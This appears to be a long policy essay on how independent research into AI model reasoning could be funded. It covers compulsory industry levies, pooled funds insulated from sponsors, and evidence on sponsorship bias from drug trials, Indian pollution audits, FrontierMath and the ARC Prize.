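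In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) told the US Congress that companies naturally put less effort into a general understanding of how models make decisions than into finding commercial uses for them. Watney called for a federal research effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project to learn how advanced models work internally.

The best reply is that governments and companies can both fund this research. Bengio also wants governments to give companies incentives to take the risks seriously, and Watney suggested that governments, philanthropies and companies could share the cost of public goods. The draft Great American AI Act would combine public and company money for government testing. It would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that evaluates AI systems, and let it charge fees to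 large developers. It would also write the national computing resource for researchers into law and create prizes for research on topics including how to interpret AI models. Those two measures would help public experiments on reasoning more than the extra testing would.

Governments could also subsidize the companies' own spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a tax incentive that would let developers keep more of the value their safety research creates for others. In the five-company example, the government would have to cover more than half of the $4 million before any one company had a reason to fund the study. Taxpayers would then be paying for a project the company had chosen.

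### Influence and in-house research

Some people oppose company funding because they expect it to influence the research. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies have reason to prefer solutions that help them financially, and that researchers outside them may find it easier to disagree. ARM Fund funds such researchers, so it has an interest in the argument, but the worry is reasonable. It applies most to money that a company awards directly. Refusing that money doesn't remove the problem, because a company can also influence research by giving only researchers it likes access to its models. The usual solution is to have an independent body hand out the money, though this doesn't always work.

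Another objection is that outside research duplicates what companies already do. Their staff know the models best, so they can often investigate a problem faster. In *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Borak (2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want safety practices to develop within the industry, alongside government oversight.

The companies have real expertise, but that doesn't let anyone else check their conclusions. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) accepts that the companies have internal safety systems but says that independent standards and auditing are missing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' published safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Outsiders also add to the number of people who can test models,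 and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that thousands are willing to do so.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives lead companies to neglect research on the harm their products do in use. Its evidence includes lawsuits against chatbot companies, but these provide little evidence about whether the companies also neglect research on how models reason. A simpler argument for independent research is that companies choose which of their own results to release.

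### Smaller developers, competitors and more capable models

A compulsory charge could hurt smaller developers if every company paid the same fixed amount. The largest would barely notice it, but a new company might struggle, leaving customers with fewer choices. Lawmakers can avoid most of this harm by exempting small companies and charging the rest in proportion to their size. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests basing regulation on how much a company spends on AI research or computing.

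The FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 has two higher tiers of this kind. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. If Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05% applied to development spending, a company at the lower spending threshold would pay about $170,000 a year and one at the higher threshold about $1.7 million, both small amounts for companies of that size.

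Outside findings may also help competitors, or help everyone build more capable models. An explanation of why a model fails can suggest a way to fix it, as Raju and Netrapalli's work on multiplication did. *Independent AGI Safety Companies*, a proposal for government-funded safety organizations, says this overlap between safety and capabilities research may require careful rules on sharing information.

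*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examined a related question by modelling a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and work on more capable models. Under the baseline assumptions, moving computing power early from customers to safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk was lower. Committing to safety research before knowing how well it would work had little downside, unless the research also made models more capable.

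The percentages depend on assumed values, but the exception is the main issue. It is a good reason to check sensitive findings before publishing them, but not to oppose outside research in general, because the companies employ far more people to make their models more capable than outsiders employ to study them. Helping a competitor fix a dangerous fault also benefits the public, even if the company that gave the access would rather keep the advantage.

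Finally, many useful experiments are cheap. Chun and Elkins, for instance, spent only $5.35 on model use for their main one. Companies have little reason to pay for experiments that universities can afford, which is a good argument against a large company fund for small studies. But the argument doesn't apply to repeated tests of agents, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars, or to experiments that need access no university can buy.

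### Which arguments support which duties

The table shows whether each argument counts for or against each kind of support. A dash means that it makes little difference.

| Argument | Cash | Credits | Access | Not blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies create the risk | For | For | For | For |
| Companies gain from trusted findings | Partly for | Partly for | For | For |
| Companies can afford it | Partly for | Partly for | – | – |
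| Only companies can provide it | – | – | For | For |
| Published findings are a public good | For | For | For | Partly for |
| Taxpayers should pay | Against | Against | – | – |
| Company support brings influence | Against | Against | Partly against | – |
| Companies already study their models | Partly against | Partly against | Partly against | – |
| A charge burdens small developers | Partly against | Partly against | – | – |
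| Findings help competitors or speed up AI | Partly against | Partly against | Against | Partly against |
| Many experiments are cheap | Partly against | Partly against | – | – |

Cash and credits get the same entries, although credits are less useful. The argument from trust only partly supports cash, because readers are more likely to believe findings that the company didn't pay for. The strongest objections to access are about secrets and security, so whether a company should grant it depends on what a researcher asks to see. Giving researchers notice of model updates is much easier to justify than giving them a copy of the weights.

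### Voluntary gifts and compulsory charges

According to the public-good argument, companies acting alone will give less than the research is worth. The small credit programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run are consistent with this, but they could also be small because the companies think the research has little value. Voluntary gifts can still pay for useful studies, but relying on them for a permanent testing programme would be unwise because a company can stop giving at any time.

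Access raises the same problem. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told US Senate leaders that companies' voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. However, paying an auditor is a different duty from funding public experiments.

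A compulsory charge solves the free-rider problem more directly. In the example, each of the five companies would pay $0.8 million and still gain $1.2 million, so they might welcome a charge that also applied to their competitors. If one company were abroad and escaped the charge, the other four would still gain $1 million each. But collecting and managing the money costs money too, and a badly run fund could easily waste the benefit.

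The form of the charge also matters. Ramzanali's many options include taxes on AI companies' revenue, windfall profits and tokens. If companies passed a token tax on to their customers, researchers would pay it too. A 1% tax would add only $7.50 to the $750 model bill for the Tower of Hanoi study, but $12,800 a year to the bill for the middle-case testing programme. A charge on revenue or development spending would not single out heavy users, although companies might still raise their prices.

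Charging AI companies does not guarantee money for research on reasoning. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* proposes using part of the revenue from AI taxes to provide steady funding for government oversight. Both are reasonable uses of the money, but scientists who want to run public experiments would benefit only if the law set some of it aside for them.

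## Does company money bias research, and can it be kept at a distance?

In medicine, studies funded by a product's maker tend to favour the product, and one main reason is that unfavourable results go unpublished. The evidence from AI is more limited and shows that company money is common, but not how much it changes the findings. An experiment with pollution auditors in India offers some hope, because their reports became far more honest when the companies they tested no longer chose or paid them. A similar arrangement could work for AI research if the companies also gave up control over the test material and the publication date.

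### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies found the product effective 27% more often. If 60 out of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often, and their conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

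The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the usual checks of how well a trial was run, and better on one, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

Companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already expect to work, which could explain favorable results without any bias in the research. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, Wyeth, the maker of Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

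On average, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it faced the same competitors without that sponsorship. Differences in dose, length of trial and type of patient did not explain this. Most of the gap disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits changed around the same time.

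The same thing could easily happen with tests of AI. Suppose a model solves a puzzle half the time, and a company pays ten teams to make 25 attempts each. Chance alone will make their scores vary by about 10 percentage points. If the company lets only the three highest-scoring teams publish, readers will see an average of about 61%, even though every team did honest work.

But outsiders can check an AI experiment much more cheaply than a drug trial. Oostrom gives an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial, while the Tower of Hanoi study would cost about $13,500. Company money therefore probably does less harm where anyone can buy access to the model and repeat the test. If the experiment needs raw chains of thought or a retired model that only the sponsor can provide, company money could do as much harm as it does in medicine.

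### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that separation works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

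- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems, so the new rules had not simply brought in more honest auditors. Pollution also fell at the plants audited under the new system, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

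Increasing inspections alone achieved less. In another part of the project, government teams roughly doubled their inspections from two to four a year. According to the preliminary analysis in a longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), inspectors cited more plants for violations, but the plants did not significantly reduce their pollution.

An AI company that hires its own evaluator is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory under the old system. A research fund could also easily copy the random checks. Suppose it pays for 100 studies at $13,500 each and has other teams repeat 20 of them, chosen at random. With the original code, a repeat might take two weeks and cost $5,500, including $1,500 for model use. The 20 repeats would cost $110,000, about 8% of the cost of the studies.

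The comparison has limits. A second technician can measure a chimney's pollution level, and a puzzle score can be checked in a similar way, but no measurement can settle whether failing at 12 disks counts as a failure of reasoning. Random assignment also requires several teams that can do the same job, which is hard to arrange for research on a model's internal workings. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much the central pool would have achieved without the random checks. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

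### How common company money is in AI research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked for financial ties between large technology companies and 267 computer science professors at four leading North American universities. It could establish the funding of 149. Of these, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point in their careers. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. If past jobs and support during graduate study also count, the number rises to 32 of 33.

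Ethics researchers were no more likely than their colleagues to have received company money. The share was 58% among ethics researchers and also 58% (48 of 83) among all the professors in the paper who worked on AI, so these figures don't suggest that companies have targeted their critics.

Abdalla and Abdalla show that many researchers are exposed to influence, but they did not test whether the money changed anyone's findings. They say they can't prove that the companies intend to influence academics, and they accept that four elite universities do not represent the whole field.

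The comparison with tobacco companies is more useful as a warning about which questions get money. The tobacco industry's research council said it had given more than $130 million to independent research, and some of that research was good. But most of its grants went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, so the council could mislead the public without altering any results. An AI company could do something similar by paying generously for research that uses its models and very little for research on how they fail.

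*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) measured company funding on a larger scale by searching the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies helped fund about 11% of the papers from 2020 and 9% of those from 2022. These are minimum figures, because authors do not always acknowledge their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers with no acknowledged funding.

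Company-funded papers were also slightly more likely to cite one another. This could mean that companies have too much influence over which ideas get attention, or that they fund better researchers or more popular topics. Gnewuch and colleagues did not test whether the papers' findings favoured the companies. An AI version of Oostrom's study would test this by comparing a model's scores on the same benchmark, with the same settings, when different funders had paid for the test.

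### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, many of the more than 60 mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a January 2025 statement, sets out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a separate check. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

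Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on the benchmark. Even then, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support without saying that OpenAI owned the problems and had the solutions.

The rest came out after a user called meemi posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied, "We made a mistake in not being more transparent". He said Epoch AI should have insisted on the right to tell the mathematicians. Its contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, without naming the company, but it told only some of them.

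Besiroglu also said OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. One of the mathematicians answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. meemi found this plausible for o3, because the problems had been written so soon before the announcement.

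A company with access to the test problems can benefit without training on them. It can run every experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the versions that score best. Competitors that have to wait for Epoch AI to test their finished models can't do that.

Later results do not suggest that OpenAI gained much. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%, while OpenAI had claimed more than 25%. The higher score probably came from a version that used more computing power, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated. It does show that independent tests are worth paying for, because this one measured the model that customers could actually buy.

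A test on harder problems gives more direct evidence. OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in the benchmark's most difficult tier, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI had never seen. That is 25% of the unseen problems and 11% of the others. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but a model that had benefited from the solutions would probably have done better on the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

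Errors in the problems caused more trouble. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that a major update had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI lists a FrontierMath data audit among its work with OpenAI that year, so the sponsor may have helped make the test more accurate. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

Epoch AI now promises to disclose its sponsors and what they can see, and it seeks full editorial control over whatever it publishes. It also depends less on any one company's contract since Coefficient Giving granted it $22.7 million in October 2026, more than four times its 2025 spending. But Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It says the gains would help it do more when its work matters most. The shares also give an organization that tests AI models a small financial interest in the industry's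 success. Moving the money to a broad index fund would reduce that interest, and keeping it in cash would remove it.

### ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzles, took company money under stricter rules. It announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring its third benchmark and said the money would pay for more and better games, the software to run them, and wider use by researchers. All five agreed to its standard testing policy.

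ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* gives sponsors no special access to private puzzles and no influence over which models the foundation tests or how. The foundation names all its donors, including those who give credits. Staff and board members must disclose any shares, advisory roles or job offers from a laboratory, and stay out of decisions about its results. The table compares these rules with the original FrontierMath agreement.

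| | FrontierMath, 2024 | ARC Prize, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the private tasks? | OpenAI owns the 300 it commissioned | The foundation |
| What can a sponsor see? | All the problems and most of the solutions | Only what any company's model receives during a test |
| Who decides when to name the sponsor? | OpenAI | The foundation, which names every donor |
| Can a sponsor stop or delay a score? | No | No |

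ARC Prize publishes the results of a model that is already on sale within 30 days of finishing the test. For an unreleased model, the 30 days begin only when the company releases it. A company that got a bad score could therefore keep the model private, improve it and release a different version, and the public might never see the first score, as with an unpublished drug trial. ARC Prize could close this gap by listing every test when it starts, even if the score comes later.

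Another weakness is that the foundation chooses which models to test. It accepts commercial models on its main leaderboard only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly API revenue, because it considers them less likely to build a model just to do well on the puzzles. This precaution is sensible, but it also favours companies that can afford to be sponsors.

Three academics, including Melanie Mitchell, review ARC Prize's methods and policy. The panel began with four members and a mandate to audit the testing process, but the current policy describes a high-level review that does not cover individual results. The panel can advise the board but can't overrule it. Mitchell's public doubts about how models reason suggest that ARC Prize did not choose its reviewers to please its sponsors. Still, occasionally checking a few randomly chosen results would better show whether staff follow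 the policy.

The policy also can't do much about worries over future donations. The foundation might hesitate to criticize a laboratory that it hoped would pay for the next benchmark, even if nobody at the laboratory asked for anything. An independent score can also be imprecise. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, with a limit of $10,000.

### How separation can work

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a pooled fund for testing AI systems. Companies would have to pay into the fund but could not run it or choose their own testers. The paper's main warning comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

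The proposal is about formal evaluations, but a fund for public experiments could work in much the same way:

1. Companies pay in advance, according to a published formula, and can't reclaim the money because they dislike a result.
2. A committee with no company members chooses the projects. Companies may give it technical advice but have no vote.
3. Researchers file a dated plan before they run the experiment. It names the models, settings and number of attempts, and says how they will analyse the results.
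4. The researchers or the fund own the tasks and the data. The company whose model is under test sees only what it needs to provide access.
5. The company gets a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out errors or security problems in a draft. The researchers then publish, whatever the result.
6. If the company still disputes the result, the fund publishes the objection and can pay a different team to repeat the experiment.

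If researchers report that a model fails a puzzle at eight disks, and the developer objects that the test used too low an effort setting, the committee can ask another team to run both settings. That should cost only a few thousand dollars, and both sides can agree beforehand on what counts as success. Under the 2026 proposal, the money would come from a protected reserve, and neither the funders nor the original testers could veto the repeat.

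The fund should delay publication only for a serious security problem, such as a reliable way to get a model to give instructions for making a weapon. Someone outside the company should decide whether the danger is real and set an end date for the delay. Otherwise a company could delay any embarrassing result by calling it a security problem.

The people who do the work may have conflicts of interest too. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in AI companies. They recommend that an audit's leader own no shares in the audited company and that other team members disclose theirs. That is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce. A fund could apply the same rule to committee members, who have more influence than any single researcher.

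Researchers may also gain from reporting that a model failed, since a dramatic failure gets more attention than a dull success. The proposal would pay testers for completing agreed stages of the work and forbid bonuses for favourable results or for finding more failures. The dated plan also helps, because a team can't try 20 puzzles and report only the one the model failed without admitting that it changed the plan.

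None of these steps gives researchers access to a closed model. A company could pay its full share into the fund and then refuse to show anyone its models' raw chains of thought. The fund would need a written promise of access along with the money, or it would pay mainly for experiments outsiders could already do.

### How existing arrangements compare

Several industries already pay for work that they do not control. The Health Effects Institute, an American organization that studies air pollution, is the closest match for public experiments on AI because it funds research. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers from around the world jointly fund the institute. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the finished work. Both are independent of the sponsors and of each other, so the people who chose a study don't judge how well it turned out.

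The institute has published findings that industry did not welcome. Industry groups had questioned two large studies that linked air pollution to early deaths. In 2000 the institute completed a reanalysis of both studies, which broadly confirmed the original results. A similar reanalysis could have helped settle the argument over Apple's puzzles, where each side ran different experiments on different models.

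Having more than one kind of funder may also help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the company's product in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded by industry alone, and in 85 of 106 trials (80%) with mixed funding. Companies may have kept the most promising trials for themselves, so the difference does not prove that mixed funding reduces bias. A change of government could also remove the public half of a mixed budget.

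Drug-review fees bring in much more money. Since 1992, American law has required drug companies to help pay for reviews of their products. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. The Food and Drug Administration makes the decision, and the companies can't choose another reviewer.

But the fees pay for a review of trials that the companies themselves usually run or sponsor. Many of the biased trials in Oostrom's data took place after the fees began. An AI fund that paid experts to review the companies' own experiments would have the same weakness. The fees also come with target times for reviews. The agency negotiates the terms with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, so the companies can ask for faster or easier reviews each time.

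The AI industry's own example is the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. Koivula and Tlaie note that an independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. They think the Forum could expand it into a larger one. That would be a quick way to start, but the companies decide whether to give more, and independent management helps only while it remains in place.

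Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its social networks, has a stronger legal structure. To fund the board's first six years, Meta put $130 million into a trust it can't revoke. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and independent trustees have to approve any dismissal. That protects money Meta has already given, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust.

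The table sums up where each arrangement is strong and where an AI fund that copied it might fail.

| Arrangement | Must companies pay? | Who makes the decisions? | Risk in copying it for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | No | Independent research and review committees | A sponsor stops paying |
| Drug-review fees | Yes | A government agency | Companies still produce most of the evidence |
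| AI Safety Fund | No | An independent non-profit at first | The fund stays small, or companies take more control |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | Board members with protected contracts | The company does not refill the trust |

A fund for reasoning research would ideally combine the institute's separate committees with compulsory fees. The US body that oversees company auditors already collects such fees from public companies and can take legal action against those that don't pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, supervises that body's budget.

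### Would a fund at 0.05% of AI spending work?

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie suggested that companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a pooled fund. The leading companies were each spending $19 billion to $100 billion on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips, so each would contribute about $10–50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and would choose and pay the people who assess the companies' models.

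The industry's spending has since grown to about $800 billion a year, so the same rate would now raise $400 million. The companies could easily afford this, at 50 cents for every $1,000 they spend. It would be harder to decide what counts, get everyone to pay, and spend the money well.

Capital spending is a poor measure of who develops frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a large part of the spending on their models appears in the accounts of data centre owners. Those owners also run ordinary business software in their data centres, and could lower their bills by classifying less of the spending as AI. If only half of the $800 billion counted, the fund would get $200 million. Charging for both owned and rented computing would reach more developers, but the rules would have to avoid charging twice for the same chips.

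The fund's income would also rise and fall with companies' investment. If companies halved their spending in a slump, the fund would lose half its income just as they were reducing their own safety work. It would need to save some of its income in good years, much like a testing group funded by donors' AI shares.

A voluntary fund would have the free-rider problem again. Suppose eight companies each spend $100 billion and owe $50 million. If one drops out, the fund still has $350 million, and the company that left can still read the published results for free. It may even gain an advantage if the fund then tests only its competitors' models. The fund should therefore test any important model, whether or not its developer pays. That would remove one reason to leave, but only a law requiring companies to pay would remove the main one. Even that law might not cover a foreign developer unless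 it applied to everyone who sells models in the country.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle, but the companies would have to take it seriously because regulators worry when competitors make decisions together. A shared payment formula is probably easy to defend. It would be much riskier to discuss release dates, agree to refuse a particular tester, or set tests that a smaller competitor can't afford. Koivula and Tlaie suggest independent management would help with these concerns.

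The formula could reveal business secrets. If the fund announced that a company had paid $37 million, anyone could work out that it had spent $74 billion on AI. Companies could report their spending confidentially to the fund's manager, who would publish the total each year and each company's payment as a broad range. Readers would still know who had paid, which matters more than the exact amount.

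The companies and researchers that the fund is supposed to keep apart could also gain influence over it. Companies would have good reason to lobby for a friendly manager or for tests that their models pass. Established research groups might use their committee seats to keep money away from newcomers. The 2026 proposal would reserve some grants for newcomers and have an outside auditor publish the fund's accounts each year. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors who work with a single company and give them a protected way to report interference.

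A larger fund would make this problem worse. At $400 million a year, it could quickly become the main source of income for people who study AI models from outside the companies. Few of them would want to criticize its rules, and a mistake by one committee could affect most of the field. Researchers would be safer if several funders remained, including some with no money from AI companies.

The field also probably could not use $400 million well at first. That is 80 times what Epoch AI spent in 2025 and nearly 50 times what METR spent in 2024. It would pay for about 99 of the middle-case testing programmes, which would need around 600 specialists in total. It could instead pay for nearly 30,000 studies like the Tower of Hanoi experiment, far more than anyone could usefully read. If the money arrived all at once, the research groups would mostly compete for the same people and push up their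 salaries.

Some useful work could use large sums sooner, such as secure facilities where outsiders could study closed models, or computers that kept retired models running. Both would need expensive machines as well as staff, but they also depend on the companies' cooperation. Until the companies agree, a rate of 0.005% would still raise $40 million a year, enough for ten of the testing programmes. The fund could increase the rate once it had more good proposals than it could pay for.

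Koivula and Tlaie designed their fund for independent assessments of models, so it could spend everything on checks for dangerous abilities and nothing on how models reason. If the founders wanted public experiments too, they would have to reserve a share for them in its rules. Even 5% of the full $400 million would be $20 million a year.

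## How does the spending compare with other science and with AI investment?

Outside research on how AI models reason costs little compared with big science projects, and even less compared with what companies spend on data centres. A standing testing programme costing $4 million a year would equal 0.0005% of the roughly $800 billion in capital spending that analysts expect from the largest US cloud companies in 2026. But this tiny share is weak evidence that the research needs more money. It is better to consider what the answers are worth, whether anyone else will pay for them, and how much money researchers could use well.

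### Why the comparisons mislead

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. It puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. That is about 14 times the public total for all twelve years and about 170 times the yearly average. The yearly ratio would be somewhat lower if public spending has grown since 2013.

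Potential contract values and budget requests also differ from money spent. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* gives a potential value of $90.7 billion for the US Defense Department's AI contracts, or 98.9% of the federal total. Potential value is what the contracts could be worth in full, not what the government pays in a year. Budget requests, by contrast, can understate spending. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in the 2026 fiscal year, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*.

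Credits for model use can't simply be added to cash, partly because they don't cover salaries. Budgets in big science can also leave out salaries. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, runs the accelerators, but universities around the world pay most of the physicists who use them, so CERN's budget excludes much of the cost of its experiments.

The biggest differences between spending figures come from what people count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses spending on "resilience", which includes $50 million from OpenAI for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity, and $10 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic effects. Neither would pay for a puzzle experiment. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI, but that covers education, computing facilities and test beds as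 well as research.

### What funders spend on understanding AI

There is no reliable total for outside research on how models reason. The closest recent estimate is for grants to AI safety as a whole and comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on an effective altruism forum. Its figures for 11 funders add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026.

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
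|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Six smaller funders together | about $20–30 million | about $50–60 million | 8 |

The 2026 column is largely guesswork. For Longview, the digest took the rise in a running total on Longview's website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubled it to cover the whole year. For the OpenAI Foundation, the digest started from the $130 million the foundation had already granted and its plan to give $1 billion to all causes. Some money also appears twice, because a few of the funders give to one another.

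The total leaves out spending by governments and the companies' own safety teams, but it includes a lot besides research on models. One of the smaller funders runs training courses, another pays for efforts to restrict AI by law, and Macroscopic's interests include the welfare of AI systems. Still, even 1% of the 2026 figure would be $18 million, enough for four of the testing programmes.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 1% and 3% of AI publications are about safety. That suggests a small field, but it is a poor measure of spending, because a paper may cost a few thousand dollars or several million, and companies do not publish everything they do. The estimates are also several years old.

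### Other sciences, year by year

The table compares annual spending in 2026 dollars. Older sums are adjusted for US consumer prices, which are now about 2.4 times their 1991 level. The CERN figure is converted at an assumed rate of $1.25 per Swiss franc.

| | Whole project | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH), fiscal 2026 | – | $47.5 billion |
| US National Science Foundation, fiscal 2026 | – | $8.75 billion |
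| Grants for AI safety, 2026 forecast | – | about $1.8 billion |
| CERN, contributions from member states | – | about $1.5 billion |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | about $6.5 billion | about $500 million |
| Its research on ethical and social questions | about $200–330 million | about $15–25 million |
| LIGO, construction and upgrade | about $0.9 billion | about $60 million |
| Illustrative AI testing programme | – | $4 million |

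The figure for the NIH, which funds medical research, comes from Legis1, a site that covers Congress. It is 1% more than the $47.035 billion that the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives for 2025. CERN's member states contribute about 1.2 billion francs a year. The US government puts the cost of the Human Genome Project at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. LIGO, the pair of American detectors that first recorded gravitational waves, cost just under $300 million to build in the 1990s and about $205 million to upgrade. LIGO's yearly figure is an average of this spending over roughly 15 years of building, and it excludes the cost of running the detectors.

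The NIH and the NSF support thousands of projects in many fields, so their budgets mainly give a sense of scale. LIGO is a fairer comparison because it is one programme with a narrow question. At $4 million a year, the testing programme would take 15 years to spend what LIGO's builders spent in one year.

But LIGO's money went on building the instrument. Physicists had no way to look for gravitational waves until someone paid for the detectors, and no company wanted to. AI companies have already built the models that researchers want to study, and outsiders can pay by the token to use them. This is partly why spending on experiments is low. The $4 million would be much larger if it included a share of the cost of training the models.

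Watney called for an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. At $500 million a year, it would cost the same as 125 of the testing programmes. Watney admits that the analogy isn't perfect, and mapping AI models would also lack a clear end point. The human genome has about three billion letters and stays much the same, so the scientists knew when they were nearly done. A map of one AI model might be out of date before anyone finished it, although the methods used to make it could carry over to the next model.

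The closest match may be the Human Genome Project's smallest budget line, the money for ethical, legal and social questions. The NIH set aside 5% of its genome money for these each year, and the US Department of Energy set aside 3%. That was four to six times the yearly budget of the AI testing programme. The agencies could reserve this money because they were spending public funds on their own project, whereas AI developers are mostly private companies.

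### One replication against another

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential cancer papers. It took eight years, cost about $2 million, and finished 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. That is about $40,000 for each completed experiment, or a little over $50,000 at 2026 prices.

A repeat of the Tower of Hanoi study with the original code would cost about $5,500, roughly a tenth as much, and the full $13,500 study would cost about a quarter as much. Much of the difference arises because the cancer team had to obtain cells, animals and chemicals, and none of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough to copy. A team repeating the puzzle study can start from the prompts in Apple's paper.

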